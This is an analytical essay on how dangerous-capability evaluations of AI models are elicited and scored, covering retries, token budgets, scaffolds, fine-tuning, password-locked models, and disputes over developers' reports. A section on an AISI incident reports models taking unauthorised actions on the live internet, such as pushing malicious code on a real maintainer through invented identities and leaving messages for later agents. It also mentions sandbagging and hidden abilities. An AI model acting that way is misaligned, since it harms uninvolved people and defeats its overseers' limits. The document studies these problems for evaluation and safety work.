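An attacker who fails once can try again. Testers measure the effect with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k. So

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a task 10% of the time, its chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A developer could truthfully report either number for the same model and task.

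The formula works for a single task but can mislead when applied to an average over many tasks. Suppose a model has an average success rate of 10% on ten tasks. If it solves each task on 10% of attempts, its average pass@10 is 65%. If it always solves one task and never solves the other nine, its average pass@10 is still 10%, and more attempts would not raise it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports OpenAI's GPT-5 results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 solved about a third of them on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts could help only with that last third, unless METR's six attempts per task were too few to catch a rare success on the tasks GPT-5 failed every time.

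Rare successes are easy to miss. Suppose a model fails a task ten times out of ten. The highest success rate that still fits this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the value of p for which ten failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.26

Ten failures therefore rule out only a true success rate above about 26%. A model with a rate just under that would succeed at least once in ten attempts almost 95% of the time, so the tester can't be confident that another ten attempts would also fail. With five attempts, the number AISI used for most of the tests above, the limit rises to 45%. A tester needs 29 failures in a row to rule out a success rate above 10%, and 299 to rule out one above 1%.

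Retries cost money too. AISI and Irregular suggest reporting the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. At $10 an attempt and a 10% success rate, a success costs $100 on average, which would deter few serious attackers.

A tester with a fixed number of tokens has to choose between one long attempt and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on their five main benchmarks. Splitting the tokens among ten attempts raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse. Short attempts help only if each one is long enough to solve the task. On The Last Ones, splitting 100 million tokens among ten attempts would leave each with 10 million, a third of what any model has needed to finish.

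In other cases, short attempts are the better choice. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, posted by joelbkr, METR researchers recall expecting models to level off on a set of machine-learning research tasks. Single attempts did tend to level off, but the best score from a growing number of attempts kept rising. The post also describes a different problem on PostTrainBench, which gives a model ten hours to improve a smaller model by training it further. Several models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to do better. Raising the time limit on a test like that has no effect unless the model also keeps working.

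### Where more tokens did little

The clearest evidence against large budgets comes from a joint exercise by government institutes from several countries. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two open models, called Model E and Model F, on two sets of hacking tasks. The harder set, Cybench, has 40 professional-level tasks, and the easier one, InterCode, has 79. Each model attempted every task ten times with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The testers then raised the limit to 5 million, except for Model F on Cybench, and calculated results for smaller budgets from the same runs.

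Doubling Model E's token limit on Cybench barely changed its success rate, which stayed at around 10%, even though about 81% of its failed attempts ended because it hit the limit. Repetition in the transcripts may explain this. In more than half of its attempts, Model E restated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next, and in 29% it repeated an identical command at least three times in a row. Model F usually gave up long before it ran out of tokens. Seah and colleagues conclude that both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens.

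So a tester can't assume that an attempt that ran out of tokens would have succeeded with more. If Model E had gained 5 points from the doubling, as in the worked example, 400 attempts would probably have shown it. But the exercise tested only one doubling, while the late successes in AISI's study came between 10 million and 50 million tokens. Both models were also weak at Cybench, and AISI had seen older models stall similarly.

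Some of the tasks may have been impossible at any token budget. An automated scan of the InterCode transcripts found internet access failures in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks. A model that can't download a file it needs will fail whether it has one million tokens or 50 million, so its score curve will look flat because of a fault in the test.

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) also found that using more tokens did not reliably improve hacking results, but it is weaker evidence. It compared ten models on ten capture-the-flag challenges, and the best performer, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, used fewer tokens than several weaker models. This shows that a weak model can use many tokens without doing well, but not how any one model's score would change with a larger token budget.

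*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares budgets for the same model by applying smaller budget caps to completed runs. Success on Cybench rose with the budget, though unevenly. On a benchmark of defensive security work, larger budgets brought no meaningful improvement. So even within cybersecurity, a tester can't assume that the relationship between budget and success on one kind of work will hold for another.

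AISI suspects that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, such as by running a program or trying an attack. This would explain why scores rose in hacking and mathematics but barely changed on HealthBench, although it fits the SWE-Bench Pro results less well. It is also unclear how much extra tokens would help in biology, where developers rely heavily on question sets, because none of these studies included questions about biological weapons. Of the two benchmarks closest in form to those question sets, Humanity's Last Exam gained 8 points without feedback and HealthBench gained almost nothing.

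### Would an attacker know which attempt had worked?

A high pass@10 helps an attacker only if the attacker can recognise the successful attempt. The same applies to the 999 answers that McFadyen and colleagues allowed. Their tests with feedback used a perfectly reliable marker to show the model when it was right. Real attackers have no such marker, but in some fields they have a good substitute.

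Hackers can usually tell whether an attack has worked. They can see whether an attack on a browser ran their code, and they can open a stolen database to check it. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback most realistic where something outside the model can check the result, as in these cases. The feedback in AISI's hacking tests showed only whether the model had finished, with no hints about partial progress, so it probably added little to what the model could see for itself. Nobody has measured how much it added, because AISI collected all the data from these tests with feedback on.

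Retries are less realistic against a live target. An attacker looking for flaws in a private copy of a browser can fail a thousand times without anyone noticing. On a company's network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can then close the way in, making a second attempt less likely to succeed. The ranges don't model this risk. A criminal who doesn't care which company is hit can avoid it by attacking ten similar companies once each. With a 10% chance at each, the chance of at least one success is again about 65%.

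In biology, finding out whether an answer is right may take weeks of laboratory work. Results from Humanity's Last Exam suggest how much that feedback matters. When models could submit repeated answers and learn whether each was correct, their scores rose by 25 points over the first answer. Without feedback, they rose by 9 points. Even that smaller gain overstates the benefit to a user who doesn't know the answer, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submitted answer was correct, and such a user couldn't have picked it out. When the researchers scored only the first or the last answer, success fell on most benchmarks.

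Other ways of choosing among answers help somewhat. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues had another model pick the best answer, which recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. Brown and colleagues, whose 2024 study METR quotes, tried taking the most common answer and using a model trained to rate answers. When answers couldn't be checked automatically, both methods stopped improving after several hundred samples. A pass@10 score on biology questions would therefore probably overstate what a novice could get from a model, while a single attempt at a hacking task understates what an attacker could get from one.

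## How much do scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning change a score?

A token budget limits how long a model can work. Testers also choose the model's instructions, tools and scaffold, any further training, and the computer it works on. The measured effects of these choices on scores range from none detectable to almost 30 percentage points.

### An estimate from 2023

Ten extra points on a mathematics benchmark and ten on a general knowledge test may not represent the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, dealt with this by converting gains into training compute, the amount of computation that goes into building a model. Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C, and a better prompt then raises its score. If reaching that score without the prompt would have taken a model trained with compute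 C′, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

For most of the techniques reviewed, getting the same improvement from more training would take over five times the training compute, and for some it would take over 20 times. The table lists examples and how each one changes the cost of running the model.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|
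| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about the same |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | over 13 on one question-answering benchmark | about the same |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | over 10 on a programming benchmark | about 80 times |
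| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained rater | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |

Toolformer, a small model trained to use tools, beat GPT-3 on three kinds of question, even though GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The extra training used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers and ran no new experiments. Many of their figures are lower bounds, and they did not have high confidence in any single one. They also noted that a gain on one benchmark doesn't mean a model has improved by the same amount overall. A calculator, for example, helps with arithmetic but not with much else.

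AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* repeats the range of five to 20 times, but it would be a mistake to apply that range to a current model. The estimate compares models from 2023 or earlier that used these techniques with the same models using almost none of them. Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools, so a current model already has much of the gain before testing begins. The remaining gain could be smaller, or it could be larger if newer models make better use of scaffolds. Davidson and colleagues noticed that step-by-step prompting helped bigger models more, but said it was unclear how the gains would change as models grew.

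### The format of a question

Changing the prompt is the easiest kind of elicitation, and even a seemingly trivial change can shift a score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. With the options, the models did 9.2 percentage points better on a general knowledge test but 19.6 points worse on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

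Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because software read the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras studied safety benchmarks rather than dangerous capabilities, but developers make the same choices of format and scoring method for their biology question sets.

### Two scaffold comparisons that seem to disagree

METR measures models' ability on software tasks with its own scaffolds, and people sometimes ask whether the polished scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell would do better. METR published a comparison of the two in February 2026.

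METR's simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. In its other scaffold, Triframe, one copy of the model advises at each step, some propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then runs the highest-rated action. OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop with a better tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code is also a loop, but the model can start helper copies of itself. Both commercial scaffolds come with long instructions, including one to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

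METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 with the ReAct scaffold and GPT-5 with Triframe, so it ran them again with Claude Code and Codex respectively. To see whether the differences could be due to chance, it resampled its results many times and counted how often each scaffold scored higher. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, close to the 50% expected if the two were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests that Triframe, METR's own scaffold, is better, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

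METR worried that Claude Code needed more tokens than ReAct, so it raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the result barely changed. It used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex and acknowledged that GPT-5-Codex might work much better in Codex, though it doubted that the switch would more than double the time horizon. METR also thought that small changes to its versions of the commercial scaffolds, such as telling the model not to give up early, could moderately improve performance.

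*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a much larger difference. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace, an independent researcher, pre-registered the study and tested five models on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. Every model ran under ReAct and under two scaffolds built around planning. In planner-actor-rater, separate roles plan the work, carry it out and review it. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan before using any tools.

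On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater, a gap of 28 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was only 6 points.

The 28-point figure leaves out attempts that hit a software fault affecting Anthropic's models. Counting those as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. ReAct also had a web browser instead of web search and lacked a text editor, so the scaffold may not explain the whole gap. The two planning scaffolds shared the same tools and helped Opus by about the same amount, which either the tools or the planning could explain.

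Comparing the two planning scaffolds with each other avoids this problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% on the harder questions with planner-then-executor and 75.2% with planner-actor-rater. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 22.6% on the easier questions with planner-then-executor, clearly worse than with either of the other scaffolds.

Starace also cites a 2025 forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a software repair benchmark with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort. METR's finding is compatible with a gap of that size because METR compared only reasonably good scaffolds, so its result is weak evidence of what happens when a tester uses a poor one.

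### Why one model gains and another doesn't

A scaffold raises a score when it supplies something the model lacks. A model that already plans and checks its work gains little from separate planning and rating roles. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off to control costs, which probably made planning scaffolds help more than they would in normal use.

A scaffold can also help only if the model has room to improve. With ReAct, Gemini and GPT-5.5 correctly answered all the harder questions that had attached documents, so no other scaffold could have raised their scores there. Haiku did so badly on documents that a better plan wasn't enough.

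Training can make a model better suited to one scaffold than another. Claude Code and Codex are mostly used by people who check in on the work, while METR's tasks run unattended. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes finished by offering further help, although there was no user. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway. METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so using the same scaffold for both would probably understate one model's capabilities.

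A scaffold can change the question itself. One scaffold that Gringras tested split each question into parts for separate copies of the model, and it usually dropped the multiple-choice options. On the sycophancy questions, this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An average across models would have hidden most of these changes.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. With faulty attempts excluded, this held for Anthropic's three models on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus, the most capable, had the largest gap. A developer therefore can't assume that a scaffold good enough for its last model will be good enough for the next. Starace suggests running at least one alternative scaffold, which would show whether a score depends heavily on the choice.

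### The computer behind the test

In an agent test, the model writes and runs programs on a computer that the tester provides. If the computer has too little memory, the model can fail a task it could otherwise complete.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Anthropic kept the model and scaffold the same and changed only the limit on computing resources, from a strict cap at the benchmark's recommended level to no cap. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

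Increasing resources to three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely changed, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the model could use methods that had been impossible with fewer resources. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of standard software. If memory is tightly capped, the machine runs out before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory.

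The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to distrust differences of less than 3 points between models unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. A few points are minor compared with the largest scaffold effects, but they could determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic adds that a developer can reserve hardware for its tests, which outside evaluators can't easily do. For this reason, an outsider may be more likely than the developer to get a score that is too low.

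### Removing refusals and training the model further

Testers who have no helpful-only version of the model can switch off the separate filters that block dangerous requests, or train the model to stop refusing. The effect on a score depends on how often the model refused. On Astra's questions about weapons know-how, these steps could have raised the score by up to nearly 27 points.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, is the strongest check on a low score. A prompt works only if somebody thinks of the right one and the model responds to it. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so testers can improve its performance without knowing exactly why it was failing. A model that still fails after serious training on similar tasks is more likely to lack the ability. Fine-tuning also takes little computation by a developer's standards, typically less than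 1% of what the original training required, according to Davidson and colleagues.

Researchers have compared elicitation methods by hiding an ability in a model and testing which methods recover it. They trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to get the same performance without it. They also made a version designed to resist elicitation more strongly.

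On multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, prompting methods such as showing the model a few solved examples recovered the ability in both versions of the model. Steering, which means adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs, did not work well. The ability was harder to recover on programming tasks, where only further training worked for the more resistant version, either training on the tasks or training it not to refuse. Combining methods tended to help.

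These researchers knew that the ability existed and how well the model could perform with the password. Someone testing a new model knows neither, and an ability that a model hides of its own accord might be harder to recover than one locked behind a password. Still, the programming results are a reason not to rely on prompting alone to rule out an ability.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the original model had the ability. Whether this matters depends on the attacker's access to the model. Attackers who can only send messages to a model on the developer's servers can't retrain it freely, so a fine-tuned score may overstate what they could do. If anyone can download the model, attackers can train it too, and the fine-tuned score is more relevant.

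OpenAI followed this reasoning in August 2025 before it released its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify. It trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate the worst a skilled attacker could do with it. The resulting versions still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold in both areas. OpenAI also concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of existing open models but would not advance them substantially.

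Outside experts, including METR and SecureBio, reviewed the method, and OpenAI acted on some but not all of their recommendations. This kind of review can catch a weak design, but it can't show how much more capability another team would have elicited from the model with its own data and training methods.

### Making the effort repeatable

AISI and METR have both written procedures to make elicitation depend less on who runs the test. AISI's checklist for its own researchers covers setting a baseline, running a pilot study, keeping test answers out of the training data, fixing glaring failures and trying every prompting technique that might help. Researchers report failed attempts as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and treats the checklist's advice on the craft as still evolving.

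METR's 2024 guidelines deal mainly with what to do when a model fails. A "spurious" failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task, for example when the model refuses or the test software cuts off part of the instructions. Testers must fix the problem or count the attempt as a success. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Testers should try to correct real failures on a separate set of practice tasks, but any that remain in the final test count as failures. Some changes involve a tradeoff because they help on one task but may hurt on another. For example, a model that checks every step may make fewer mistakes but run out of tokens. Testers can either fix failures from such tradeoffs as they arise or work on them only in the practice tasks.

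METR lists repetitive behaviour and giving up early among its examples of spurious failures, and Models E and F showed these behaviours in the international hacking exercise. If a little extra training would have fixed these problems, the flat scores in that exercise reflected weak elicitation more than a limit on what the models could do.

METR's guidelines would also let an outsider check the testers' work by reading the transcripts. Testers must explain every failed attempt, and if a score drops significantly after they exclude or rerun some attempts, METR regards that as evidence of gaming. After testing, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to improve it, which would measure part of the shortfall G.

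When METR published these guidelines, it had not carried out a full evaluation under them, and it called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". Evaluators who follow the same checklist can also spend different numbers of hours on each step. Starace notes that METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study, and less on the others.

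### A realistic test that reached real people

Hackers have internet access, so a hacking test without it may understate what they could do with a model's help. AISI therefore gave models open internet access in some of its tests. In July 2026, a few of those models used that access against people who had nothing to do with the test.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge on simulated networks, using seven models. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten of the runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

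In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This also compromised the test, because runs that share information aren't independent.

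AISI's security team discovered the activity on July 28, about three days after it began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The cause was partly a mistake in the task instructions, which in some runs led the model to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended limits. However, models also went beyond those limits in some runs with the right instructions. AISI had not specifically told the models not to deceive people or misuse the internet. According to OpenAI, the instructions did identify the networks the models were supposed to attack and named several systems as out of bounds.

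*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently used unsound reasoning to conclude that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. Testers therefore can't rely on a model's own judgement to keep a realistic test within bounds.

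AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It also searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI announced on October 1, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it could resume most of its testing. It had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them. Its researchers now have to justify giving a model internet access, which used to be the default in these tests.

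During the pause, OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities and released it in November. The new controls could also lower some scores, because a model may fail a task if it can't download a tool that a real attacker would have. Astra still completed every Zero Energy test under these controls. A less capable model might depend more on tools from the internet, and if it failed, AISI would have to work out whether the model or the restriction was the cause.

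## Do developers' own tests understate what their models can do?

The experiments described so far deliberately varied a test's settings. In a few other cases, a model received two very different scores on the same dangerous capability test, either because two teams ran it separately or because the developer later recalculated its own results. The three best-known cases date from 2024 and early 2025 and involve models that were replaced long ago. The gaps had different causes, and none of the three cases shows that a developer wanted the low score.

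### Meta's hacking test with tools added

In April 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, alongside its Llama 3 models. For the hacking tests, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) used software to generate short programs with security flaws, then asked language models to exploit the flaws. Most of the programs were new, so the models couldn't simply recall the answers.

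In the buffer overflow tests, a program copies the user's input into a space in memory too small to hold it, and the excess overwrites a value stored next to that space. A model earned half marks for changing that value and full marks for bringing it within a set range. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1, and most models scored zero. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

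Glazunov and Brand (2024), two researchers at Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, thought the tests were unrealistically hard. The model received the source code and had to reply with only the answer. It couldn't reason in writing, run the program or correct an answer that was nearly right. They ran the same tests through Project Naptime, a scaffold that let the model reason at length and gave it a code browser, Python for calculations and a debugger for watching the program run. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and software checked whether the attack had worked.

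They also changed the memory corruption tests, in which the model has to crash a program. They added a tool that stops the program as soon as it misuses memory, so that fewer successes went unnoticed. Later they found that an unexpected character could crash many of the programs without the model finding the planted flaw. They removed this shortcut and reran the tests.

The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's scores. In the memory corruption columns, every row after the first includes the better crash detection.

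| Set-up | Buffer overflows | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Meta's prompt with better crash detection, one attempt | not used | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

On buffer overflows, most of the improvement came from the tools and the room to reason. Without them, GPT-4 Turbo reached only 0.20 even with twenty attempts. That score came entirely from half marks, because its answers varied in length and were sometimes about right by chance. On memory corruption, Naptime barely beat Meta's prompt on a single attempt once both had the better crash detection, and it had a larger advantage only when the model could try many times.

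Glazunov and Brand describe the memory corruption result as a rise from 0.24 to 0.76. GPT-4 Turbo itself scored 0.16 at the start, and 0.24 was probably the best score of any model in Meta's tests. Without the shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's final score was 0.55, so part of the gain came from a fault in the test.

Weaker models often gained less. With 20 attempts at the buffer overflows, Naptime raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score only from 0.19 to 0.21. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26, then 0.72 after the researchers added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability. Meta had left this requirement out of its prompt.

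Glazunov and Brand had interests of their own, since Google competes with Meta and a large improvement was good publicity for a Google tool. But they reproduced Meta's scores before changing anything, and OpenAI's model, not Google's, got the best results. They also wrote that such tools needed substantial progress before they could make a real difference to security researchers' daily work. Meta was therefore probably right that the models posed little practical danger, even though its test couldn't support that conclusion.

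This case is weaker evidence of bias than it first appears. The model whose score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 was made by OpenAI, and Glazunov and Brand published no results for Llama 3. Bhatt and colleagues had used default settings for every model, so they understated a rival's ability as well as any ability they missed in Meta's own model. They also presented the tests as a demonstration of the benchmark, not a comprehensive assessment. Meta was about to let anyone download its model, so a finding that no current model was dangerous suited the company. That might explain why it accepted scores near zero so readily, but careless use of default settings would explain it too.

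Meta later reported less that outsiders could check. Its model card for Llama 4 mentions tests of automated cyberattacks but gives no quantitative results, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of company disclosures.

### Two scores for the same Claude model

METR built RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which a score of 1 very roughly matches a human expert. In early 2025 Anthropic ran part of it on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which scored 0.24, and on the earlier Sonnet 3.6, which scored 0.21. METR had previously got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks.

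The two testers' scores for one model differed by 0.30, ten times the difference Anthropic found between its two models. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, drew attention to this gap in a June 2025 AI Lab Watch post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

Anthropic had warned readers that "the scores we measure are not directly comparable to METR's reported scores" and attributed this to differences in infrastructure. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, though he allows that there might be a good reason. The testers may also have counted attempts differently. On research tasks like these, METR's researchers have found that the best result from many attempts keeps rising after the results of single attempts level off. If METR's 0.51 was the best of several attempts and Anthropic's 0.21 was an average, both could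 have elicited the model equally well. Chance may also have contributed, since Anthropic made only four attempts on one task and the results varied a lot between attempts.

If Sonnet 3.7 had the same shortfall, its reachable score would have been

0.24 + 0.30 = 0.54

That is still only about half the expert mark. Anthropic named no other threshold for this test, so readers can't tell whether an error of that size would have changed its decision. Anthropic probably wasn't trying to hide the gap, since it pointed readers to METR's scores, but it didn't state the gap's size or direction.

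### One attempt or several

Google DeepMind at first gave its model one attempt on its only test of AI research ability and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, and the result was about 0.72, according to AI Lab Watch. For comparison, a model that passes a single task 15% of the time would need about eight independent attempts to reach that level:

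1 − 0.85^8 ≈ 0.73

Both numbers are correct for the same model, but the higher one is the better guide to how much the model could speed up AI research. A laboratory can run the model several times and keep the best result, and many research tasks come with their own measure of success, such as how fast a program runs. DeepMind also made the correction itself, though it made its model look more dangerous, which a company determined to keep the score low would not have done.

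OpenAI and Anthropic likewise gave their models one attempt on AI research tasks. Anthropic had originally planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because it expected that a model with even that low a success rate could be made far more reliable without much trouble.

Of everything in Stein-Perlman's post, this switch is the hardest to explain as a mistake, because Anthropic had already written down the reason for the stricter rule. It doesn't prove bias, since a developer can compensate for fewer attempts by lowering the threshold. A model that passes on one attempt in ten would fail a 50% threshold for single attempts but pass a 5% one. But the switch would be harmless only if Anthropic had lowered its threshold at the same time, and Stein-Perlman reports no such change.

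He found something similar in biology. For Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that models scored so high on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, that the company would "no longer consider it a valid rule-out evaluation". In its report on Claude 4, Anthropic did not repeat this warning and said only that its models were below the threshold on that test.

### Stein-Perlman's case against the reports

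AI Lab Watch argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic declared their models safe without explaining how their published test results supported that conclusion. This, rather than elicitation, is Stein-Perlman's main complaint.

OpenAI tested its o3 model on four sets of biology questions. It described the first set as close to saturated, meaning that o3 got nearly everything right. On the others, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but not yet there. It didn't say what result would have led it to a different conclusion. DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in this area and published scores from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

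The cyber reports had the same problem. OpenAI said its models couldn't solve professional-level capture-the-flag tasks often enough to be dangerous, but it didn't say how often would be enough, and Deep Research had solved 70% of them without internet access. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7 on all three of its cyber ranges. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of them, so Opus 4 must have done well, yet Anthropic considered the danger ruled out. Stein-Perlman thought DeepMind's cyber results were low enough to suggest that its models were safe, but DeepMind also didn't state its thresholds.

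To rule out a dangerous capability, the model's reported score plus the amount by which it understates what the model can do has to be below the threshold. If the developer doesn't state the threshold, readers can't check the claim, even if elicitation was perfect.

Second, he argues that elicitation was also poor. Companies sometimes withheld important tools, or recorded a failure when a model gave up early or put a correct answer in the wrong format, problems that a real user could fix. His evidence is mostly the three cases above. He calls his examples "cherry-picked" and says that there is too little public information for a systematic analysis. Even so, he concludes that models' reported capabilities are overall "substantially—sometimes massively—weaker than their true capabilities".

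The examples don't support so general a claim. They show that a shortfall can be very large, but not how common such shortfalls are, because they were picked for looking bad. Someone who repeats a developer's test and gets the same score has little to write about, so he may never have heard of cases where the score held up. OpenAI's worst-case study of its gpt-oss models, published two months after his post, is one example of a developer putting serious effort into getting a high danger score.

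There are better reasons to expect the shortfall to be widespread. Most of the faults he lists can only lower a score, and AISI's experiments with larger budgets showed that many scores are still rising when the test ends. These reasons apply to any tester in a hurry, so they support his claim that companies underestimated their models but don't show that the companies' interests contributed. He doesn't accuse the companies of underestimating their models deliberately, and he grants that some of their odd choices might be justified if they explained them.

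### What has changed since 2025

Several of the rule-out claims that Stein-Perlman attacked no longer hold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's ratings of Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry for the two models the company released in November. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released at the High level for AI self-improvement. In September, OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be below that level. OpenAI wouldn't have reported these ratings if it always arranged its tests to stay under the next threshold.

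Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, places the model between the company's first and second thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Google uses a lower alert threshold to give warning before a model reaches what it calls a Critical Capability Level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber capabilities but not the critical level. If Google responds when a model reaches the alert threshold, this safety margin makes it less likely that a dangerous model will go unnoticed because of an under-elicited score.

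The favourable conclusions therefore now concern higher thresholds, where a mistake would matter more. OpenAI still has to rule out the Critical level in biology. Mowshowitz, who reviews each major system card, doubts that the GPT-6.2 models have reached it but says he is "not so confident that they don't" deserve the rating. He notes that their scores on the tests for the High level were slightly lower than the previous model's, and he worries about sandbagging. Weaker elicitation or chance could also explain a small drop.

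### Danger tests and product benchmarks in the same launch

Comparing how a developer tests the same model for marketing and for safety would reveal more about its motives than re-running old tests. Suppose it gives the model ten attempts, a large token budget and its best scaffold on a coding benchmark that it uses to sell the model, but only one attempt, a small budget and a basic scaffold on a similar danger test. The developer couldn't blame the difference on a lack of skill or money, because it had enough of both for the coding benchmark.

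Using the same settings for danger tests and product benchmarks would be evidence against bias, but it wouldn't prove that the danger tests were good enough. A single attempt is a sensible basis for a product benchmark because customers want to know how often a model succeeds the first time. But an attacker can try again, so a developer that reported single attempts on both kinds of test would still understate the danger.

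Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the 2026 system cards. It would require the number of attempts, token budget, scaffold and safeguards for every test. Such details are often missing even for ordinary benchmarks, as McFadyen and colleagues found with token limits. If a developer reports a dangerous capability score without a token budget, that is weak evidence that it is hiding something, because testers also omit budgets from results they have no reason to hide.

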